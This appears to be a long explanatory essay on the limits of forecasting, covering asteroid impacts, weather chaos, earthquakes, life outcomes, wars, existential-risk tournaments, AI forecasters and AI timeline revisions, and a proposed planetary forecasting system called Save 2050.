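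A collision between 2024 YR4 and the Moon remained possible for another year. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) estimated its probability by simulating copies of the asteroid on slightly different orbits. Of these, 410 hit the Moon, or 4.1 per cent. In February 2026, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues used the James Webb Space Telescope to find the asteroid again when no telescope on the ground could, and ruled out an impact in 2032 (*JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026).

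Their figures are enough to check the calculation by hand. Before the new observations, the best estimate of the asteroid's position in 2032 was about 9,800 kilometres from the middle of the strip of positions that would lead to a lunar impact. The strip was 2,630 kilometres wide, and the standard deviation of the estimate was 23,000 kilometres. A normal distribution with these values puts 4.2 per cent of the probability inside the strip, which is very close to the simulation's result. After the new observations, the standard deviation was 720 kilometres, and the nearest edge of the strip was 28 standard deviations from the best estimate. The same observations ruled out any collision with the Earth for the next hundred years.

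### The asteroids nobody has found

Astronomers can forecast the path of an asteroid only once they have found it. Surveys are most complete for the largest asteroids, which are the easiest to see and the most dangerous. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 874 known near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, which could do global damage, and estimates that 50 remain to be found. Astronomers have therefore found about 95 per cent of them. Of those more than 140 metres across, which could devastate a region, they had found 11,373, or about 45 per cent, with an estimated 14,000 remaining. The Washington Times (2026) reported that NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the share at about 40 per cent in February 2026. The two figures probably differ because the number of undiscovered asteroids is uncertain.

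New telescopes should close much of this gap. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile began a ten-year survey in June 2026, and the share of asteroids over 140 metres that have been found is expected to rise to 70 per cent, according to The Planetary Society's *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory*. NASA is also building an infrared space telescope to find asteroids that are dark in visible light. It will launch no earlier than September 2027, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026). But de Wit and colleagues warn that the new surveys will find many small asteroids that soon fade from view, and that there will be too few telescopes to follow them up.

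### Pushing an asteroid aside

Astronomers have also tested whether a forecast would be useful. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The 570-kilogram spacecraft was travelling at about 22,500 kilometres an hour, according to Scientific American's *NASA changed an asteroid’s orbital path around the sun*. Mission leaders had aimed to shorten Dimorphos's nearly twelve-hour orbit by 73 seconds, according to Science News Explores' *NASA’s DART spacecraft changed 2 asteroids’ orbit around the sun*, and the impact shortened it by 33 minutes.

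Much of the extra push came from rock that the crash threw backwards into space. *NASA’s DART mission changed orbit of asteroid Didymos around sun* (O'Neill, 2026) reports that this debris roughly doubled the spacecraft's effect on the pair's path around the Sun. Their speed along that path changed by only 11.7 micrometres per second, or about 370 metres a year. In November 2026 the European spacecraft Hera arrived to inspect the damage. *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (IT-Online, 2026) describes a crater across the whole width of Dimorphos, a tumbling motion and hundreds of boulders in orbit nearby. Several of these findings surprised the mission's scientists, who had been able to predict the asteroid's position far better than the effects of the impact.

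Early warning makes an asteroid much easier to deflect, because a small change in its speed adds up over the years. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) calculated that a projectile weighing tens to hundreds of kilograms, launched in late 2027 or during most of 2028, could shift that asteroid by 1,000 kilometres by 2032. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so an asteroid heading for the middle of the planet would need a harder push. No such spacecraft is ready, and The Washington Times reported in February 2026 that humanity currently had no way to deflect an asteroid.

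### Why better measurements buy so little time for the weather

Between close encounters with planets, the error in an asteroid's predicted position grows roughly in proportion to time. If astronomers measure its speed ten times more precisely, their forecast stays useful for about ten times as long. But the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its present state grow exponentially. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this in 1961, when he restarted a computer weather simulation from a printout that gave 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run eventually bore no resemblance to the old one.

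For a chaotic system, the time until a forecast becomes useless is approximately

*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Here *T* is the forecast horizon, δ is the error in measuring the present state, Δ is the largest error the user can tolerate, and ln is the natural logarithm. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate at which small errors grow, so an error δ becomes δe^(λt) after a time *t*. Setting this equal to Δ and solving for *t* gives the formula.

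If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measuring ten times more accurately replaces δ with δ/10, which adds (ln 10)/λ, or 6.6 days, to the horizon regardless of its original length. A hundredfold improvement adds 13 days, and a millionfold improvement adds about 40.

The formula probably overstates how far ahead weather can be forecast. In 1969 Lorenz argued that errors in small features, such as individual clouds, double much faster than errors in large ones and then spread to larger scales. If so, each improvement in measurement would extend forecasts by less than the one before, and even almost perfect measurements would leave a limit of about two weeks. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang et al., 2019) used modern simulations to estimate that reducing today's measurement errors tenfold would add at most five days.

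Planetary orbits are also chaotic, but errors in predicting them grow very slowly. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to about 150 metres in 10 million years but to 150 million kilometres in 100 million. Asteroids that pass close to a planet become unpredictable much sooner, because the planet's gravity magnifies small differences between their possible paths. Long forecasts are therefore possible in chaotic systems, but whether they give people enough warning depends on how fast errors grow.

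### What AI has changed

Conventional weather models solve equations for the motion of air, heat and moisture. Since about 2022, researchers have trained neural networks on decades of past weather to predict the next state of the atmosphere directly. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam and colleagues, 2023) compared one such model, GraphCast, with the leading conventional forecast on 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast was more accurate on 90 per cent of them, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one machine. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenCast, which gives a range of possible outcomes up to 15 days ahead. GenCast was more accurate than the leading conventional system that also gives a range of outcomes on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures. The European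 Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own AI model as a regular service in February 2025.

The new weather models need much less computing power than conventional forecasting and are meaningfully more accurate. Conventional forecasts had been gaining about one day of useful range per decade. But the new models still improve forecasts mostly within the two-week limit implied by Lorenz's argument.

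Some researchers think the two-week limit on weather forecasts is wrong. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions fed to GraphCast until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less error at ten days and kept some skill beyond thirty. Vonich and Hakim conclude that forecasts could reach far past two weeks with accurate enough starting conditions.

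They found those starting conditions using later weather data, though, which a real forecaster would not have. When they gave the same conditions to a different AI model, the improvement peaked at 21 per cent, which suggests that much of the adjustment had compensated for GraphCast's own faults. AI models may also be unreliable evidence about chaos. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, introduced tiny errors into another such model and found that they grew far too slowly, a flaw that makes the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the two-week limit is too pessimistic, although it may be.

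Models that learn from past weather can underestimate events stronger than any in their training data, a weakness that matters more for catastrophes than for ordinary weather. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, removed all the strongest hurricanes from a model's training data and then tested it on one. It predicted a weaker storm. It did better when the training data included comparable storms from a different ocean, so the model could generalize from one region to another but not to storms stronger than any it was trained on.

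### Earthquakes

Seismologists can estimate the probability of a large earthquake in the Los Angeles area over the next 30 years, but they cannot predict its date because of how earthquakes grow. An earthquake starts when a small patch of a fault slips. Whether it stops there or grows into a rupture hundreds of kilometres long depends on stress and friction along the fault, which nobody can measure in enough detail so far underground. Geller, Jackson and colleagues argued in *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997) that a large earthquake may be just a small one that failed to stop. If so, large earthquakes may have no distinctive warning signs.

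The best test of intensive monitoring took place at Parkfield, California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there roughly every 22 years, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. In the 1980s government scientists forecast with 95 per cent confidence that the next one would come by 1993, and they covered the area with instruments. It came in September 2004, eleven years late. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun and colleagues, 2005) reports no clear warning sign in the records, even though the fault was one of the most closely watched in the world.

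Some researchers still hope to find a signal that precedes large earthquakes. In *The precursory phase of large earthquakes*, Bletery and Nocquet (2023) combined satellite positioning data from before 90 large earthquakes and saw what looked like a fault beginning to slip about two hours ahead. The geologists Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard then removed noise shared by nearby stations, and the apparent signal largely disappeared. Even if a signal of that size were real, it would be too faint for existing instruments to detect before an individual earthquake.

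### Can anyone predict how a child's life will go?

There are far more records of people's lives than of faults, and social scientists have directly tested how much these records help with prediction. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used the study to run a prediction competition. They gave researchers almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also provided six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and how much material hardship it faced. Entrants then had to predict the same outcomes for families whose results the organizers had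 withheld.

The 160 teams that submitted valid entries used methods ranging from simple regressions to complex machine learning. The organizers scored them on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is only about 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average. The organizers also built a simple model from four variables that a sociologist might choose: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the nearest equivalent of the outcome at age nine. The best entries did only slightly better than this model. The teams also tended to go wrong on the same families, whatever method they used.

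To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They divide the prediction error into two parts. Irreducible error is the variation that remains among people whose recorded data are identical, because something important happened after the data were collected or was never recorded. Learning error is the gap between an algorithm's prediction and the best prediction the data could support, and it arises because the algorithm was trained on too few examples.

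Recording more about each person can reduce the irreducible error, but it also makes every combination of facts rarer, so an algorithm needs data on more people. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many variables. Lundberg and colleagues expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

Denmark offers a way to test this, because its government keeps linked records on the whole population. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2024) used registers covering about six million people. They represented each life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change of address, and trained a model called life2vec on these sequences using the methods behind language models. One of its tasks was to predict which people between 35 and 65 would die within four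 years. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, life2vec scored 0.41, about 11 per cent better than the best alternative they tried.

That is useful but far from certain, even with some of the most complete records any country has. It is also hard to compare with the American result, because death in middle age often follows an illness that doctors have already recorded, whereas no register records why a teenager stops doing homework. To test fairly whether near-total data helps, researchers would need to predict the same outcome twice, once from a survey and once from the registers.

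### Wars

Armed conflict is closer to the dangers that a global monitoring system would have to foresee. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, publishes monthly forecasts of deaths in fighting up to three years ahead. Such systems are good at identifying where violence will continue, because the best predictor of fighting next month is fighting this month. Outbreaks in peaceful countries are harder to predict. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2022) presents a model that uses millions of newspaper articles. It can rank peaceful countries by risk better than chance, but much less accurately than it ranks countries with recent violence.

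Researchers often measure the accuracy of civil war forecasts by pairing cases where war broke out with cases where it did not, and counting how often the model gave the first a higher risk. Guessing would be right half the time. Blair and Sambanis (2020), in *Forecasting Civil Wars*, reported a little over 80 per cent for new civil wars up to six months ahead. Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, found mistakes in that analysis. When they corrected them, the theory-based model that had seemed best did worse than several of its rivals. Even at 80 per cent, most of the countries ranked as highest risk would stay at peace in any given month, because new civil wars are rare.

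More computing power does not give forecasters more wars to learn from. In *Predicting armed conflict: Time to adjust our expectations?*, Cederman and Weidmann (2017) doubt that big data will bring a breakthrough. They expect forecasts to work best over short periods and in limited areas where the pattern of violence is already established. A war between nuclear powers would fit both conditions poorly.

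### Which of these limits would more data remove?

Forecasts fail for different reasons, and more monitoring would help with only some of them.

| What limits the forecast | Example | Would more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked yet | Undiscovered asteroids | Yes, a great deal |
| Instruments cannot measure the cause | Stress and friction deep in a fault | Perhaps, if someone invents the instruments |
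| Too few past cases | New wars in peaceful countries | Slowly, as cases accumulate |
| Small errors grow exponentially | Weather | A little, with diminishing returns |
| Later events will decide the outcome | A child's grades six years on | Only as those events happen |

It is usually hard to tell whether an unexplained outcome belongs in the last row or whether forecasters have overlooked something. Salganik, Dodds and Watts found a way to separate the two in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs online and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds", where participants could also see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song.

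All eight worlds started with the same songs and the same kind of audience, yet different songs became hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. No data about the songs or the average listener could have identified the winners in advance, because the outcome depended on which songs the first few visitors happened to choose. Someone watching the downloads come in could have improved the forecast over time, but would have had less and less time left to act on it.

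Researchers who expect better models to close the gap can reply that past failed forecasts relied on thin data. The Fragile Families variables came mostly from surveys conducted years apart, whereas AI systems can now learn from conversation. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions in each person's place. The model matched participants' answers 85 per cent as well as participants matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later.

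This is much better than anything in the Fragile Families Challenge, and it suggests that some of what looked like randomness was missing information. But the simulations reproduced attitudes people already held when they were interviewed, whereas an eviction or an attack depends on what happens to them afterwards. A harder test would be to have the simulations predict what the same 1,052 people will do over the next six years, and then check how many predictions come true.

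## Can anyone forecast an invention or an unprecedented catastrophe?

Astronomers forecast asteroid impacts from known physics, and conflict researchers forecast wars from earlier wars. Neither method works for a weapon that nobody has invented, and there are no earlier cases of human extinction to forecast from. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre concluded that some inventions are impossible to forecast, however much data is available.

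### Popper, MacIntyre and the wheel

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of human knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow. He was arguing against historicism, the belief that social science should discover laws of history and use them to foretell the future.

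Popper considered the second step decisive. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* quotes him as writing that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who knew the content of tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. He also argued formally, using a technique he credited to Alan Turing, that no predictor, human or machine, can work out its own future results before reaching them.

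MacIntyre illustrated the point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster describes the rim, hub and spokes, then realizes that the prediction can no longer come true, because describing the wheel amounted to inventing it. MacIntyre used the term "radical conceptual innovation" for an invention that depends on a concept nobody yet has. Nobody can predict such an innovation without supplying the concept, though historians can explain it afterwards.

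Both arguments are convincing about forecasts that specify the content of a discovery, but a forecast can leave the content out. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells described cities destroyed by "atomic bombs" and dated the discovery behind them to 1933, the year Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The date was luck, and Wells's bombs, which went on exploding for days, were nothing like the real ones. But Wells understood, without knowing about neutrons or chain reactions, that atoms hold enormous energy and that somebody might learn to release it.

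How useful such a forecast is depends on who needs it. A government deciding how much to spend on shelters or vaccines may need only rough odds that somebody will invent a much cheaper weapon. Police looking for the people building it need to know what those people would buy, which requires some knowledge of how the weapon is made. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, nobody would have known to watch for glass and batteries just from a warning that cheap bombs were coming.

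Popper also said that his argument applies only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome, and he accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. His argument therefore mostly doesn't apply to a nuclear war fought with existing missiles.

Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that forecasting dangerous AI differs from forecasting climate change only in degree, since forecasters can extrapolate trends such as the falling price of computing. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion* replies that climate forecasts rest on physical laws, which hold everywhere and always, whereas trends stop. But the temperature in 2100 also depends on how much fuel people burn, which physical laws don't determine. And a trend that might stop can still support a probability, if someone has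 checked how often similar trends continued. So whether technology forecasts are good enough to use depends on their track record.

### What Wolpert's theorem rules out

Popper claimed that no predictor can foresee its own results. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, David Wolpert proved a related but more general result in physics, that no two computers can each be guaranteed to predict the other correctly.

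The proof needs only two yes-or-no questions. The first computer must predict whether the second will output 1 or 0. The second must give the opposite of what the first will output. If *a* is the first computer's answer and *b* the second's, the first is right only if *a* = *b*, and the second is right only if *b* = 1 − *a*. These conditions cannot both hold, so one of the computers must be wrong.

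The result holds no matter how fast the computer is or how much memory it has, even if the system it predicts is not chaotic and even if somebody gives it the correct answer in advance. It assumes only that people can set up the two computers independently and put such questions to them. The universe would have room for a copy of any computer humans could build, so Wolpert concludes that no computer can infallibly predict every system outside itself. The same reasoning rules out a general-purpose device that infallibly observes or controls everything.

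The result concerns infallible prediction. Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) restates it as showing that no algorithm for predicting the future of physical systems is always correct, and his *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) also concerns predictions guaranteed to be correct. The theorem does not rule out a forecaster who gives 70 per cent to events that happen 70 per cent of the time, because those forecasts do not guarantee the outcome of any one event. It also does not limit how often astronomers can be right about asteroids, because asteroids do not compute the opposite of the forecast.

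Wolpert's proof rules out a machine that foresees every danger without fail, but not a monitoring system that removes 90 per cent of a risk. A more practical problem is that people may hear a forecast and act against it, which is better discussed alongside the proposals for forecasting the whole world.

### Mapping technologies before anyone builds them

Bostrom compares invention to drawing from an urn without looking. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thinks people should try to see what they might invent. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes a map of possible technologies and the links between them, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, where a player must discover one thing before another. Researchers would mark the dangerous branches so that governments could avoid them or prepare for them.

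Ćirković compares the task to repairing a car. A mechanic can find a fault among tens of thousands of parts without knowing every part, though a driver who knows nothing about engines might despair of finding it. The mechanic knows roughly how the groups of parts fit together and which ones tend to fail. Ćirković argues that technology is easier to map this way than abstract science or art, because engineers develop each device through steps that they can explain in terms of related devices. The work could start with exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics permits and what humans could plausibly build. Researchers could then combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations into a ranking, as some have already tried for the aerospace industry.

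The obvious objection is that the number of possible technologies and combinations is enormous. If nobody has predicted a technology so far, its connection to present knowledge is probably weak. The danger may also come from how society uses an invention. Ćirković's example is neurotechnology that distorts public debate, which would be much harder to model than a bomb.

Ćirković answers that experts have often declared things impossible that later became routine. Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of, and Orville Wright thought no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković admits that such cases do not prove the map is feasible, but he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic.

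This is a weak answer. A list of mistaken sceptics leaves out the sceptics who were right, such as those who doubted perpetual motion. And a government that plans to rely on the map needs evidence that the map will be good, whoever has the burden of proof in a debate. The atomic bomb is a discouraging test case. A map drawn in 1930 from known physics could not have included a neutron chain reaction, because James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932. MacIntyre's argument also applies, since anyone who describes a truly new weapon on the map in useful detail has partly invented it. A published map would help attackers as well as defenders.

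Trying to forecast some dangerous technologies is more promising than trying to forecast all of them. Researchers can already describe many ways in which biology might become more dangerous, because the methods involved extend existing ones. Cataloguing these possibilities would cost much less than surveillance, though it might miss the surprises that worry Bostrom most.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

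The largest attempt to estimate existential risk numerically ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters have outstanding records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The experts specialized in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

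The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000.

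The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 9 per cent and of extinction at 1 per cent, while the median expert put them at 20 and 6 per cent. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction caused by AI, which superforecasters put at 0.38 per cent and AI experts at 3 per cent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the disagreement, although the organizers had paid participants to be persuasive.

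By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical participant's, though it still did not beat the trend rule.

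The participants especially underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6 per cent. AI systems did so in July 2025. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

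The AI results damage the superforecasters' credibility more if the four results were independent. In that case, the superforecasters' probabilities imply that the chance of all four happening was about 1 in 32,000. But a general improvement in AI would raise all four scores together. If the results were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 2.3 per cent, or 1 in 43, which is low but not low enough to show that the superforecasters were incompetent.

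The pattern has continued since then, though. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly. This weakens the case for settling the disagreement about extinction by trusting superforecasters because they have the best general record.

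### AI forecasters

Since 2022, AI systems have improved from poor forecasters to very good ones. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute said that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continually updated test. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

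Parity here means that the two groups' scores are statistically indistinguishable, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The article, written by someone who works with an AI forecasting company, compares the tournament results to exhibition matches because they are not strict head-to-head tests. It says the machines' advantage is that they can do research in half an hour that would take a skilled person a week. For one question, an AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

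In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* described AI as equal to or better than the best humans at predicting whether something will happen by a certain date. It put general-purpose models about six months behind specialized systems. Anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe also needs answers to conditional questions, such as how its probability would change if governments did one thing instead of another. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

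AI forecasters, like human ones, are poor at predicting progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it has since done so. Superforecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly. That works well for elections but may be the wrong method for a fast-changing technology.

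Nobody knows how much better forecasting can get. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at roughly 70 per cent, and the chance that humans are already near the limit of what anyone can predict at 30 per cent. The earlier evidence on children's lives and hit songs suggests that at least some questions have such a limit, but it doesn't show where the limit lies for wars or inventions.

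### How fast a forecast can change

The AI Futures Project, a research group, revises its AI forecasts several times a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecast timelines had shortened only slightly and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

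Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, also reports experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

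The main cause was a report of 5 November by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's contribution alone multiplied the pace by 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

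Good forecasters should revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, and the probability that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth also moved sharply within days. But astronomers anywhere could check the asteroid's position, whereas Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. Some forecasters also revised their forecasts less. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

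Such revisions make planning difficult, whoever turns out to be right. In August, Kokotajlo's even-odds date was about 28 months away. By November, the group's forecast left 14 months at most. A safeguard that takes two years to build would have seemed feasible in August but not in November. Bostrom expects the Panopticon to take many years, so a government could not safely wait for an alarming forecast before starting.

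### Fifty quiet years

People will soon be able to check forecasts of whether superhuman AI will arrive by the end of 2027. Forecasts of the yearly risk of extinction are much harder to check. If the risk is a constant *p* each year, the probability of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Annual risk | Chance of 50 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 99.5 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 95 per cent |
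| 1 per cent | 61 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

Fifty years without a catastrophe are strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, but they do little to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. Those fifty years are 0.951 / 0.605 = 1.57 times as probable under the lower risk, so someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the lower risk 61 per cent and the higher 39 per cent. It would take about 330 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1. The difference matters because the chance of a catastrophe over a century is 63 per cent under the higher risk and less than 10 per cent under the lower.

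The problem gets worse with smaller risks. The tournament's superforecasters put humanity's chance of surviving until 2100 at 99 per cent, and its experts put it at 94 per cent. Nobody could compare these forecasts after an extinction, and survival would be only weak evidence for one over the other. Someone who began with even odds between them would move to about 51 to 49 in favour of the superforecasters.

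That last point may weaken the evidence further. People can only look back on a past they survived, so they would find no extinction in the record no matter how high the risk had been. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Philosophers disagree about whether and how to correct for it. The effect is less of a problem for catastrophes that leave many survivors, because the survivors can count them.

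### What calibration can show

Forecasters can test small probabilities if they have enough questions. Someone who gives 0.1 per cent to each of 1,000 independent events should see about one of them happen. If about ten happen, the true frequency was closer to 1 per cent. An engineer could run such a test on the failure of individual machines, but there is no comparable set of a thousand cases for testing forecasts of extinction.

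A good record on ordinary questions still shows that a forecaster can weigh evidence and does not habitually exaggerate. Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to events that happen 10 per cent of the time deserves little trust about extinction. But a good record can't show whether the skill carries over to events with no precedent, and the superforecasters' results on AI suggest that it may not carry over even to a fast-moving technology. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk, so picking the most accurate participants would not settle who is right about extinction.

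One way around this is to look for earlier events that would reveal which side is right. The institute tried this in a follow-up project with people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. Together they searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

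Researchers could also train an AI without any knowledge of recent decades and have it forecast them. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this experiment as the ideal test of long-range forecasting. It would provide decades of results without the wait, but it would reveal little about extinction, because humanity survived every period that researchers could use.

Forecasts of catastrophe are becoming cheaper to produce and more frequent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a public dashboard, launched by the institute in September 2026, on which several AI models continually estimate the probability of catastrophes. For comparison, it cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2050. Such a dashboard can quickly show that the models' estimates have risen, and the reasons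 they give may be worth reading. But a government that promised to act at an annual risk of 1 per cent, and not at 0.1 per cent, could not tell from a record without catastrophes whether the risk had reached its threshold.

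## Could one system forecast the whole world?

Most forecasters study one danger at a time, but dangers affect one another. A drought can raise food prices, and high food prices can help bring down a government that has nuclear weapons. Save 2050, the proposal for planetary forecasting published in August 2026, would connect forecasts of all such events in a single system. Zhang and colleagues want to build it because they suspect runaway AI, accelerating economic growth and climate breakdown will reach a crisis at about the same time. They call this the "singularity crisis" and present it as a hypothesis.

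### How Save 2050 would work

Any person, company, public agency or AI system could register a forecast. The entry would give the claim, its date and place, a probability, the conditions it depends on, the evidence behind it, and the other forecasts it relies on. If a forecast of carbon emissions assumes a particular energy policy, the system would record that link and could revise the emissions forecast when the expected policy changed.

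Zhang and colleagues propose feeding forecasts into a large simulation instead of averaging them, which is the usual way to combine them. The simulation would compute the forecasts' joint consequences and produce several coherent versions of the future. The idea comes from meteorologists, who run a weather model dozens of times from slightly different starting points, correct the runs when new observations arrive, and then run them forward again. But weather models are built on the laws of physics, and nobody has comparable equations for societies. Zhang and colleagues admit this, and warn that a wrong simulator would be far more dangerous than a single wrong prediction.

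The public would use the system like a search engine, either asking for the most likely future or describing a scenario and asking what would follow from it. One sample question is what the weather and rush-hour traffic in Beijing will be like on the evening of 5 July 2050. The weather part is a poor example because the atmosphere is chaotic. The best possible answer would describe typical July evenings in the climate of 2050, and anything more specific would be made up.

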